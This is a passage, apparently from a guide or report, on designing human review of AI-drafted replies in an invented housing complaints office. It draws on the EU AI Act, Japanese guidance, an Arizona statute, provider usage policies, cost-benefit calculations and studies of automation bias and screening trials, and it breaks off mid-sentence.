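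The Act's transparency rules, in Article 50, have applied since 2 August 2026. A provider must design a chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that this duty covers an organisation that puts its own brand on a chatbot. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The rule on text doesn't cover a private reply to a tenant, but it might cover an AI-written page about a danger in the building.

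### Japan's guidelines and Arizona's statute

Japan's communications and economy ministries ask for similar things in their joint, non-binding *AI Guidelines for Business*, which reached version 1.2 in March 2026. The guidelines cover developers, providers and "AI business users", who correspond roughly to deployers.

Since their first version in 2024, the guidelines have recommended that businesses guard against excessive reliance on AI, giving automation bias as an example. Business users should stay within the provider's intended uses and understand the output's accuracy and risks before relying on it. The guidelines also recommend that organisations consider bringing in human judgement at an appropriate time instead of leaving a decision to AI alone. They do not specify when, so a company has to decide this for each use.

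The annex has checklists that help a company see whether it has dealt with each principle, and a worksheet for working out concrete measures for its own situation. For example, the complaints office could turn "consider human judgement" into "the duty manager confirms every low-urgency label on a letter that mentions a child". The association can use the worksheet even though the association is in England, but the map should label anything that comes from the worksheet as voluntary.

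Arizona's rule is much narrower. Under House Bill 2175, in effect since 1 July 2026, a health insurer's medical director must individually review a claim or an advance request for treatment before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source, whether software or a colleague.

The statute requires human review of denials and leaves insurers free to automate approvals. This directs clinicians' limited time to the outcome that can hurt the patient, and a landlord could do the same by requiring a person to review every refusal of a repair. But this only works if somebody recognises the refusal. An insurer knows when it has denied a claim, but the complaints office did not know that politely offering an appointment in three weeks amounted to ignoring the mould.

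### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

An AI provider's usage policy can require a review that no statute requires. The association may have no contract with the company whose model runs inside its complaints software, so it should ask the software supplier which model it uses and which terms it has to pass on. Providers revise these policies, so the map should record each policy's version date.

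OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (29 October 2025) prohibit automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including housing, employment, credit, insurance and medical care. They also prohibit tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The policies do not define "high-stakes" or say what the human review must consist of. A filter that discards complaints about dangerous housing could plausibly fall under the ban on automated decisions, while a drafting tool that leaves sending to a caseworker probably complies.

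Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (version of 15 September 2025) is more specific about who reviews and when. For high-risk uses in fields such as law, healthcare, insurance, finance, employment and housing, a qualified professional in the field must review the advice or decision before the organisation sends it out or makes it final. The organisation must also tell the customer that AI helped produce it. Both duties apply only to output that reaches consumers. The housing entry covers eligibility, including leases and home loans, so a reply about a leaking window probably falls outside it.

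These policies are enforceable mainly by the providers, who can cut off a customer's access. The policies would be little help to a tenant who received a bad letter, but they show what the providers consider too risky to leave to the models alone.

### What the texts leave to the organisation

Authority, competence and timing appear in most of these texts, though not always together:

| Text | Authority | Competence | Timing |
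|---|---|---|---|
| UK draft guidance | Discretion to change the decision | Training in the system's logic, limits and risks | Before the decision applies |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Power to override or stop | Necessary competence and training | While the system is in use |
| Japan's guidelines | Left to the organisation | Understanding of accuracy and risk | At an appropriate time |
| Arizona's HB 2175 | The medical director's independent judgement | Medical | Before the denial |
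| OpenAI's policies | Not specified | A licensed professional for licensed advice | Not specified |
| Anthropic's policy | Not specified | A qualified professional | Before the output is final |

None of these requirements sets a number of minutes per case or a minimum catch rate. The closest is the AI Act's rule on certain biometric identification systems, which requires two people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* also highlights this rule. Two people could meet the required number even if each only glanced at the screen.

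Leaving the numbers out makes sense because a parking fine and a cancer scan need very different amounts of attention, and a figure in a statute would soon be out of date. But without them, an office could give its caseworkers authority, a day of training and thirty seconds per letter, and still claim on paper to have human review. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

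The criteria allow a rough estimate of the minimum review time. If a caseworker must take the relevant data into account and needs two minutes to read a two-page letter, a thirty-second target is too short to meet that criterion. The association can time a few caseworkers on real letters and record the result on the map as the minimum review time. The criteria can't be used to estimate the catch rate in the same way, because a reviewer can meet all five and still overlook the mould. The association would have to test the reviews to find the catch rate.

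### Whether oversight rules can do harm

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules of this kind can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. His first objection is that the research he reviewed suggests people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. They defer to the algorithm when it is wrong, and when they overrule it they often make the decision less accurate or less fair. Telling them to use their discretion, or calling their role "meaningful", does not make them able to oversee the algorithm well.

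The second objection is that if oversight doesn't work but everyone treats it as a safeguard, it gives agencies a reason to adopt systems they would otherwise have had to reject. It also shifts blame, because when something goes wrong the agency and the software company can point to the official who approved the output. In the complaints office this would be the caseworker, who didn't choose the summariser or set her own target.

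Green would require an agency to show first that using the algorithm is appropriate at all, and that evidence supports the form of oversight it proposes. The public would then get a chance to review and approve this justification before the agency went ahead. Much of his evidence comes from risk scores and similar predictions, so it bears less directly on drafted letters, where a reviewer can compare the text with its source. Whether anyone has tested the reviewer is an equally relevant question for letters.

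UK law makes his worry concrete. Meaningful human involvement takes a decision out of the ADM rules, even if its effects are significant. Once an organisation claims that a person decides, it no longer has to offer the Article 22C safeguards, including the right to human intervention. An employer or landlord with a weak reviewer therefore has an incentive to describe her as a strong one. The regulator can reject that description only after someone investigates, as the ICO did with the hiring managers who barely looked at low-scoring candidates.

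Still, abolishing the rules would not produce the institutional review that Green wants, and in many offices it would remove the human reviewer. A legal requirement gives caseworkers grounds to ask for more time and regulators a standard to enforce. The AI Act also doesn't rely on oversight alone. It requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Green's objection is strongest against treating a reviewer's presence as proof that a system is safe, and much weaker against requiring a reviewer as a minimum.

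The association can apply part of his remedy without waiting for Parliament. It can record, next to every compulsory review on the map, any evidence that the reviewer catches material errors. For most steps, the entry today would be "none". Until it has that evidence, the association should offer tenants an explanation and a quick route to a second person, even where a caseworker has approved the reply and the law no longer requires it to.

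## Choosing where people check and how much they check

The law requires some checks in the complaints office, but the association has to decide where else in the workflow a person should check the AI's work, which letters she should check, and how long she should spend on each. Her hours are limited and a hurried check may catch very little, so more checking is not always better.

### Five places for a check

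People can check the AI's input, a result that one AI step passes to the next, or the output before it takes effect. They can also check a sample of outputs afterwards, or re-examine a case when the person affected appeals.

| Place | In the complaints office | What it can catch | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Someone looks over the scans before the AI reads them | Missing pages, illegible handwriting, another tenant's file | Anything the AI then gets wrong |
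| Intermediate result | Someone reads the 50 letters the filter removed, or compares a summary with its letter | Real complaints removed as spam, missing facts | Mistakes in later steps, such as a promise that appears only in the draft |
| Output before it takes effect | The caseworker compares the draft with the letter before she presses Send | Missing facts and false promises | Letters that never led to a draft, and time already lost in the queue |
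| Sample afterwards | A colleague checks some of the sent replies | A recurring flaw, and roughly how common it is | Most individual errors |
| Appeal | A tenant objects to a reply | Errors that only the tenant could recognise | Errors the tenant doesn't notice or hasn't the energy to contest |

People should check the result while someone can still reverse it. The map already shows the last chance to do this at each step, such as just before someone presses Send on a reply, but a letter that reports something urgent may need an earlier check. An AI agent may pass several of these points before anyone sees a finished result.

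The check should also come before an error spreads to later steps. If the summary omits the mould, the draft will probably omit it too. If the office files the summary in the tenant's record, the next caseworker will start with the same information missing. Correcting the summary takes a minute, but finding every document based on it could take an afternoon.

Finally, the reviewer has to be able to see the source. A caseworker who compares the draft with the summary will find that they agree, because the AI wrote one from the other. If the original letter is hard to open at the chosen point, the association should put the letter on that screen or move the check.

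These rules can conflict, because an early check cannot catch later mistakes. In the complaints office, the AI drafts the reply straight after the summary, and the office sends nothing out in between. One check with the letter open, just before the reply is sent, can therefore cover both steps. The filter needs its own check, because the letters it removes never reach the caseworker.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) offers some evidence for early checks. In this experiment, the same language model produced social science studies from four datasets under two arrangements. In one, the AI ran every stage alone. In the other, ordinary code prepared the data and did the statistics, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and publication. She approved the question and the method before she could see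 the final estimates, so she could not excuse a weak method because the results were exciting. Three experts who did not know which arrangement had produced each study then looked for critical defects. By their count, 72 of the 100 unsupervised runs failed, compared with 16 of the 100 supervised ones.

The gap probably overstates what the human gates achieved. Zhu and colleagues did not count a flawed study as a failure if the person refused to publish it, an option the unsupervised arrangement lacked. This is a reasonable way to score a safety check, but someone who rejected every study would score perfectly. The experts still judged that 35% of the supervised runs lacked a credible method for establishing cause and effect, compared with 69% of the unsupervised ones.

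The supervised arrangement also combined human gates with ordinary code. To separate their effects, Zhu and colleagues made another 80 runs, 20 for each combination. The failure rate was 20% with both, 35% with only the ordinary code, 45% with only the gates and 70% with neither. When ordinary code was in place, removing the gates added only three failures in 20 runs, which could easily be chance. Replacing AI with ordinary code seems to have helped at least as much as the gates, so before the association assigns someone to check a step such as calculating a repair deadline, it should ask whether that step needs AI. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long people spent at the gates, so we can't tell whether the gates were worth the time.

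### When a check pays for itself

A check pays for itself when it prevents more loss than it costs. Four quantities matter:

- p is the chance that the output contains a material error;
- d is the catch rate, the share of those errors that the reviewer finds and corrects;
- L is the average loss from an error that gets through;
- c is the cost of one check.

The reviewer finds and corrects an error in p × d of her checks, and each correction saves L on average. The check therefore pays when

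p × d × L > c

In the invented complaints office, 4% of drafts contain a material error, and caseworkers catch 70% of these errors. An error that gets through costs £60 on average, and a three-minute check costs £1.50 in staff time. Checking a draft saves an average of 0.04 × 0.70 × £60, or £1.68, which is 18p more than the check costs. The break-even error rate, c ÷ (d × L), is £1.50 ÷ £42, or about 3.6%. Below that rate, checking costs more than it saves.

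Checking all 1,000 drafts takes 50 hours a day, or about seven people working full-time. It costs £1,500 and prevents £1,680 in losses. If the catch rate falls to 50%, it prevents only £1,200, and the office loses £300 a day. The break-even catch rate is 62.5%, so a modest decline in attention would turn the gain into a loss. The office would not notice the decline from its timesheets, because the caseworkers would still spend as long on each letter.

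The formula also leaves out errors that a reviewer introduces into correct drafts. If she introduces a material error into one correct draft in 200, at £60 per error, that costs about 29p per check, which is more than the 18p gain. If the estimate of L covers only the landlord's costs, such as compensation and a second letter, the formula also leaves out harm to tenants, such as a lost day at work or a child's cough.

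The same formula works for the filter. Spending a minute on each of the 50 removed letters costs £25 a day. If one of them is a real complaint and the reviewer recognises it nine times in ten, the check pays for itself if losing a complaint costs more than about £28, which leaving one unanswered probably does.

### Sending the riskiest letters to a reviewer

*Routing* means using a stated rule to send some outputs to a reviewer and let others pass. The error rate averages 4% but may differ widely between letters. Suppose the system flags 200 letters a day whose drafts have a 12% error rate, and the other 800 have a rate of 2%. The flagged drafts contain 24 errors and the others 16, for the same total of 40 as before.

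| Policy | Hours a day | Errors caught | Errors sent | Savings minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 0 | 40 | £0 |
| All 1,000 drafts, three minutes each | 50 | 28 | 12 | £180 |
| 200 flagged drafts, three minutes each | 10 | 16.8 | 23.2 | £708 |
| 200 flagged drafts, five minutes each | 16.7 | 21.6 | 18.4 | £796 |

The last row assumes that two more minutes raise the catch rate from 70% to 90%. The extra time costs £200 a day and prevents another £288 in losses, so it is worth spending. But reviewers may need more than extra time to catch more errors, so an office that simply allowed five minutes might not reach 90%.

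Routing saves money partly by letting more errors through. The office would send about 18 faulty replies a day if it checked only the flagged letters for five minutes each, compared with 12 if it checked every letter for three minutes. Checking an unflagged letter costs £1.50 and saves only 84p on average. It would be worth the money only if L, the cost of an error, were more than about £107, so whether the 800 unflagged letters get a reviewer depends largely on the estimate of L.

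The office should also consider how error rates vary among the unflagged letters, not only their average. If 100 of the 800 have a 5% error rate, checking those 100 is worthwhile even though checking all 800 is not. The office should start with the letters most likely to contain an error and stop when the next letter's chance of error falls to 3.6%.

The legal requirements on the map still apply, so a draft that refuses or delays an important repair should go to a reviewer, whatever its predicted error rate, unless the association provides the legal safeguards.

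### Testing the system's confidence

A common way to choose which letters to flag is to give each output a confidence score and send those below a cut-off to a person. The score might come from the probabilities the model assigned to its words, from prompting the model to rate its own confidence, or from a separate program trained to predict errors.

None of these is reliable until someone has compared it with real outcomes. A polite apology that ignores the mould can still get a high score, because the score may reflect only the wording, and a problem the model missed won't necessarily lower it. To test the scores, the association can have people check several hundred past drafts against the letters without seeing the scores, then calculate the error rate for each score range. Drafts with low scores must contain clearly more errors than drafts with high ones, though the scores don't need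 to be accurate percentages. If the error rates are about the same, picking letters at random would work just as well.

Breast screening provides the best evidence that routing by a tested score can work. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) describes the MASAI trial, which used an AI risk score from 1 to 10 to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms with scores of 8 or higher.

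The scores were not probabilities, because the provider had set the scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations would get each score. But the researchers had evidence about what a score of 10 meant. Earlier studies had applied the same version of the AI to past screenings and found 87–90% of the cancers detected at screening in that group. A safety analysis partway through the trial found a similar concentration:

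| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

About 7% of the examinations contained 85% of the cancers the radiologists found. These figures exclude cancers they missed, and a lone radiologist who saw a low score might have been less alert. The trial therefore had to follow the women for two years and count *interval cancers*, those diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one was due.

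*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists in the AI group found 338 cancers with 61,248 readings, while those in the standard group found 262 with 109,692. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and its rate of false alarms was not significantly higher.

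In the final results, published in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI, and the data ruled out an increase of more than about 18%. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", with 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, but a difference that small could be chance. The results better support the conclusion that screening did not get noticeably worse when most scans were read once instead of twice.

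The trial has limits as a model for other offices. The radiologists, most of them experienced, did all the reading at one centre with one AI system, and the marks on the images may account for some of the extra cancers found. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. A much larger British trial may show whether the results hold elsewhere. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, it will include nearly 700,000 women over three years and test whether most images need only one specialist.

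MASAI also had a radiologist read every image, and the AI decided only whether a second radiologist would read it too. Copying this in the complaints office would mean checking all 1,000 drafts once and the 200 flagged ones twice, which is much more work than the routing in the table. The trial is therefore good evidence for using a tested score to decide what gets a second check, but weaker evidence for using one to remove the only check.

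### Choosing what to check within a letter

A reviewer with three minutes also has to decide which parts of a draft to check. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied a similar choice in *When Should Humans Step In?*, using 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. They divided reviewing into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and whether the evidence supports the claims. An AI system scored each paper on all ten. A statistical model then combined these scores with human judgements on a few aspects to predict the paper's average score from its real reviewers.

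The predictions based only on scores from the AI model GPT-5-mini were off by about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. Adding human judgements on the three best aspects reduced the error to 0.475, about the same as the 0.481 error from using human judgements on all ten aspects without the AI. Results with two other AI models were similar.

Tan and colleagues' rule picks aspects by multiplying how much people's judgements vary in ways that the AI's scores don't predict by how strongly that variation affects the outcome. If the AI always rates clarity one point too high, nobody needs to check clarity, because subtracting a point corrects the score. In every test with three aspects, the rule picked originality, significance and the evidence for the claims.

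Asking people about the aspects on which they will probably disagree most with the AI worked worse than Tan and colleagues' rule. With two aspects, it made the predictions 0.08 to 0.14 points less accurate. The size of a disagreement doesn't show whether it is a constant bias or whether it affects the result.

Tan and colleagues worked from existing reviews, so no reviewer changed how she worked for the study. They used an AI system to extract the human judgements from those reviews, which also supplied the scores that the model had to predict. This overlap probably made the results look better than they would be in practice. In a stricter test, they used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' scores, and three aspects still gave 89–95% of the improvement that all ten gave. They make no claim about hours saved, because a reviewer has to read the paper however few questions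 she answers.

A caseworker has to read the letter for the same reason, but she doesn't have to compare everything in the reply with it. If past errors mostly involve hazards, promises and dates, she should check those against the letter and skip the tone. The association would need its own record of errors to choose what she checks, because ICLR papers don't show what goes wrong in replies to tenants.

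### Fixed rules for rare, serious harm

Tan and colleagues' rule never selected ethics, because only 1.6–3.8% of the reviews discussed it. The rule selects for variation, so it passes over important aspects that rarely come up. They recommend always asking a person about such aspects, regardless of the rule. In their tests, this took one extra question per paper and barely changed prediction accuracy.

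The cost formula has a similar weakness for rare, serious errors, because its inputs are hard to estimate. Suppose one draft in 10,000 ignores a danger to someone's life, which in this office means about one every ten working days. If a check costs £1.50 and catches 70% of these drafts, checking every draft for this danger pays only if the average loss per case exceeds about £21,400. An estimate of £20,000 would mean checking no drafts for it and £25,000 would mean checking them all, but nobody can put a price on a child's health that precisely. The error rate is hard to estimate too, because a random sample of 300 drafts has a 97% chance of containing no such case.

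The association should therefore always send certain letters to a person, however confident the system is. These might include any letter that mentions mould, gas, fire, a lack of heating, self-harm or a sick child. A simple word search can find these letters, but it should search the original text because the summary may have left out the crucial word. Letters that the software can't read reliably should also go to a person.

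A word search will flag some harmless letters, such as one thanking the landlord for removing the mould. If it gives caseworkers 40 extra letters a day to check, at three minutes each, the work takes two hours and costs £60, a modest price for no longer relying on an average in these cases. The search will still miss a tenant who writes about "black stuff on the wall", so the office also needs a way to find problems in the letters that nobody checks.

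### Sampling the letters that nobody checks

If reviewers see only flagged letters, the office learns nothing about errors in the other 800, and its estimate that 2% of them contain errors could become badly out of date. A *sample review* checks a random share of these letters to estimate the error rate for the whole group. Tan and colleagues also recommend full human reviews of randomly chosen cases. The choice has to be random because caseworkers might otherwise pick short or interesting letters.

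Suppose a reviewer checks 300 random drafts and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The reviewer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of error-free checks gives the approximate upper limit at the same confidence level, so 100 error-free checks give a limit of about 3%.

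This assumes that the reviewer finds every error. If she catches only 70%, a clean sample of 300 puts the true rate below about 1.4%. Sample reviews should therefore be slower and more careful than ordinary checks. Even a 1% error rate would mean eight faulty replies a day among the 800.

With the office's 2% error rate, a careful reviewer would expect to find about six errors in 300 drafts. Six errors are compatible with a true rate from roughly 0.7% to 4.3%. That range includes the break-even rate of 3.6%, so the sample would not show whether leaving these letters unchecked makes sense. If the office checked 900 drafts and found 18 errors, the upper limit would fall to a little over 3%, below the break-even rate. Checking that many would take six weeks at 30 drafts a day.

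Daily samples offer individual tenants little protection. At a 2% error rate, a sample of 30 drafts contains an error on only about three days in seven, and the other 770 drafts go out unchecked each day. The sample is useful because it helps the office decide when to move the cut-off or stop using the system.

### When there are more letters than reviewers can handle

A review plan that works at 1,000 letters a day may fail when the AI makes it easy to produce more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documented this at a software company, using data on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of *pull requests* per engineer. These are proposed code changes, which a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product.

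By April 2026, each active developer was producing 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and the company's total had grown 3.1-fold. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer had doubled. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total also grew, the number without human review rose roughly ninefold.

The remaining human reviews became less thorough. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that reviewers had a fairly fixed capacity for careful work and simply approved the rest.

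He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did a rough measure of follow-up repairs. Some of the lost reviews may have been unnecessary. But these measures miss many defects and don't detect code that works now but will be hard to maintain. The company was unusually enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit spending on it, so other companies may see different results.

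Public software projects show a milder version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. This gap disappeared when the paper weighted results by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it.

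Teams can add an AI reviewer to help with the load. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. But in a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI for reviewing were no less likely to have difficulty keeping up, although developers said it helped with speed and quality. Teams with the heaviest load may also be the most likely to adopt AI review, so this result doesn't rule out that AI review helps.

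He and colleagues advise companies to plan reviewing capacity as carefully as output and to decide in advance which changes can skip human review. The complaints office can do this by working out how many errors an hour of checking catches:

- The first three minutes on flagged letters catch about 1.7 errors an hour.
- Extending those checks to five minutes catches another 0.7 for each extra hour.
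- Three-minute checks of the other letters catch about 0.3 an hour.

An hour of checking costs £30 and each error costs £60, so checking pays for itself if it catches at least one error every two hours. When there isn't time to check everything, the office should first do the checks that the law or its own fixed rules require, then work down this list from the top.

Suppose the number of flagged letters doubles to 400 while the office still has 16.7 hours a day for checking. It could check 200 of them for five minutes each and catch 21.6 errors, or check 333 for three minutes each and catch about 28. Checking all 400 would leave two and a half minutes per letter, barely more than it takes to read two pages. The 67 letters left over from checking 333 should wait until the next day if their deadlines allow. Otherwise, a manager should decide whether to pay for more hours or send the letters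 unchecked, and record the decision.

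## Making a review catch errors

The cost calculations for the complaints office assumed that caseworkers catch 70% of the material errors in the drafts they check. In a published test of a very similar task, physicians caught only about a third of the faulty drafts. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the study, in which Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it, but on average they missed 66.6% of the faulty ones. At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each faulty draft, and only one physician addressed all four.

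Some of the errors had serious safety implications, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Even so, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use. Four faulty drafts are too few to predict the catch rate in another workplace. But if the caseworkers also caught only a third of the errors, each £1.50 check would save only about 80p.

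### Doctors who received wrong advice

Training people to use AI doesn't reliably protect them from its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

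Physicians who received only correct advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The advice was wrong in only half of the second group's cases, so the gap on those cases was probably about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from good advice helping the first group rather than bad advice hurting the second.

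Wrong advice had a similar effect before chatbots. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial of AI-assisted pathology that found much less harm. Pathologists' accuracy fell in 32 of 5,264 readings (0.6%) after they saw the AI's output, and only 12 readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. One reason is that the AI made only 120 incorrect predictions in all. If the 12 cases all fell among those 120, about one in ten wrong predictions did harm. That is still much better than the physicians did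 with the draft replies, which suggests that over-reliance varies a lot with the task and the people.

### When errors are rare

These experiments may overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because errors were common in several of them. Over a fifth of the drafts in Biro's study were faulty, as were half of the recommendations in the Pakistani trial's treatment group. In the invented complaints office, a caseworker sees a material error in only one draft in 25.

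Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target miss it more often when it rarely appears. Reading a letter differs from searching an image, but later research points the same way. Margondai and colleagues cite vigilance research finding that people who monitor a rarely failing system get worse at it the longer they continue. They also describe an experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool evaluated CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose tool was deliberately imperfect. The image searches concerned what people notice, but the recruiters' results suggest that people also put in less effort when they expect the machine to be right.

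Routing helps a little with this, because a caseworker who checks only the flagged letters finds something wrong in about one draft in eight. The association could also limit checking to an hour at a time, with other work in between. There is evidence that attention declines, but it doesn't show that an hour is the right limit.

### What the reviewer needs

The regulator's draft criteria for meaningful involvement cover several of a reviewer's practical needs, but an office can wrongly believe it meets them. The last column below lists signs a manager can look for.

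| The reviewer needs | In the complaints office | How its absence shows |
|---|---|---|
| A stated question | "Does the reply deal with every hazard, request and date in the letter?" | Reviewers mostly correct tone and commas, and two people check different things in the same draft |
| The source beside the output | The letter is open next to the draft | The logs show replies going out without anyone opening the letter |
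| Enough time | Time to read the letter, compare the draft and repair it | Approvals take less time than reading the letter would |
| Subject knowledge | She knows which damp is dangerous and what the repairs policy allows | Reviewers improve the wording but pass promises the association can't keep |
| Authority to reject without penalty | A stopped reply doesn't count against her daily target | Almost nobody rejects anything, even in weeks when tenants report many errors |
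| A route for escalation | A named duty manager answers urgent queries within the hour | Doubtful letters wait in the queue, or go out with vague wording |

"Please review this reply" is a weak instruction because a caseworker can follow it without looking at the letter it answers. She reads the draft, finds it polite and clear, and has done what she was asked. If she is asked what hazards the letter mentions, she has to read the letter itself, including page two.

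Time pressure makes automation bias worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. Unneeded drafts add to this load. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the AI drafts they were given in live work. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply, which added to the work of reviewing. The complaints office should turn off drafting for letters that need no answer before it asks reviewers to read faster.

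The time allowed for review also has to cover fixing the errors found. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis that compared AI-generated replies with real ones, using 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. A caseworker who notices that the mould was left out has to rewrite the letter and arrange an inspection. If her target allows time only for reading, each error she finds puts her behind, which gives her a reason to stop looking.

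People may lose subject knowledge when they only review. Margondai and colleagues discuss a 2025 study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Before their hospitals introduced AI assistance, the doctors found adenomas, a type of growth, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The result is at most a warning, since critics point out that the study included only 19 doctors and that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. Fern Halper, an analyst whom TechTarget interviewed, worries that junior staff will never learn to handle difficult cases if AI takes over the easy ones. The association could have each caseworker answer a few letters a week from scratch, which takes little time and also gives new staff some practice.

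Reviewers need the authority to reject a draft and also a way to escalate one they can't judge. A caseworker may be free to stop a reply and still not know whether the mould counts as an emergency. If her screen offers only "Send" and "Reject", she has to guess. A low rejection rate could mean that the drafts are good or that reviewers are afraid to reject them. To find out which, the association has to look at whether reviewers rejected drafts that it knows were wrong.

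### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Hiding the AI's answer until people have recorded their own can make them think for themselves. Researchers call features like this *cognitive forcing*. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on AI, but people rated such interfaces less useful than ones that let them act quickly. *Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (Islam, Sami and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding as a warning that an interface can be pleasant to use without producing careful checks.

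A more recent study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), used the same order of steps with a language model. In it, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone. They then saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that retrieves and cites medical sources, and rated whether each source supported that answer. Finally, they could keep or change their own answer.

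Physicians first recorded their own answers and then saw CORA's, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their 215 initially wrong answers and changed 23 of their 521 correct answers to wrong ones. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases, so recording an answer first did not always stop them from abandoning it. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer from the start, so it can't show how much the order mattered.

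In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors made better diagnoses than with conventional resources whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. This weakens any claim that people must always go first. In the complaints office, the main reason for the caseworker to go first is that listing the tenant's problems before seeing the summary gives her something to compare it with. Her list will include the mould if she has read the letter properly.

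The drawback is that she has to read the letter, which the summary was supposed to save her from doing. Once she has read it, she hardly needs the summary. For letters that a person has to check anyway, the office might do better to leave out the summary than to pay for it and then hide it.

### Checking claims against the source

A reviewer can also split the output into claims and check each one against the source. AI can help with this, but the kind of help matters a lot. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind by paying people online to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini model were factually accurate. An AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of the assistant's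 work or none of it.

On the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, people without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw the search results and quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, reached 73.3%. No other version led to a significant improvement. The difference becomes clearer when the results are split by whether the AI's hidden or visible verdict was correct:

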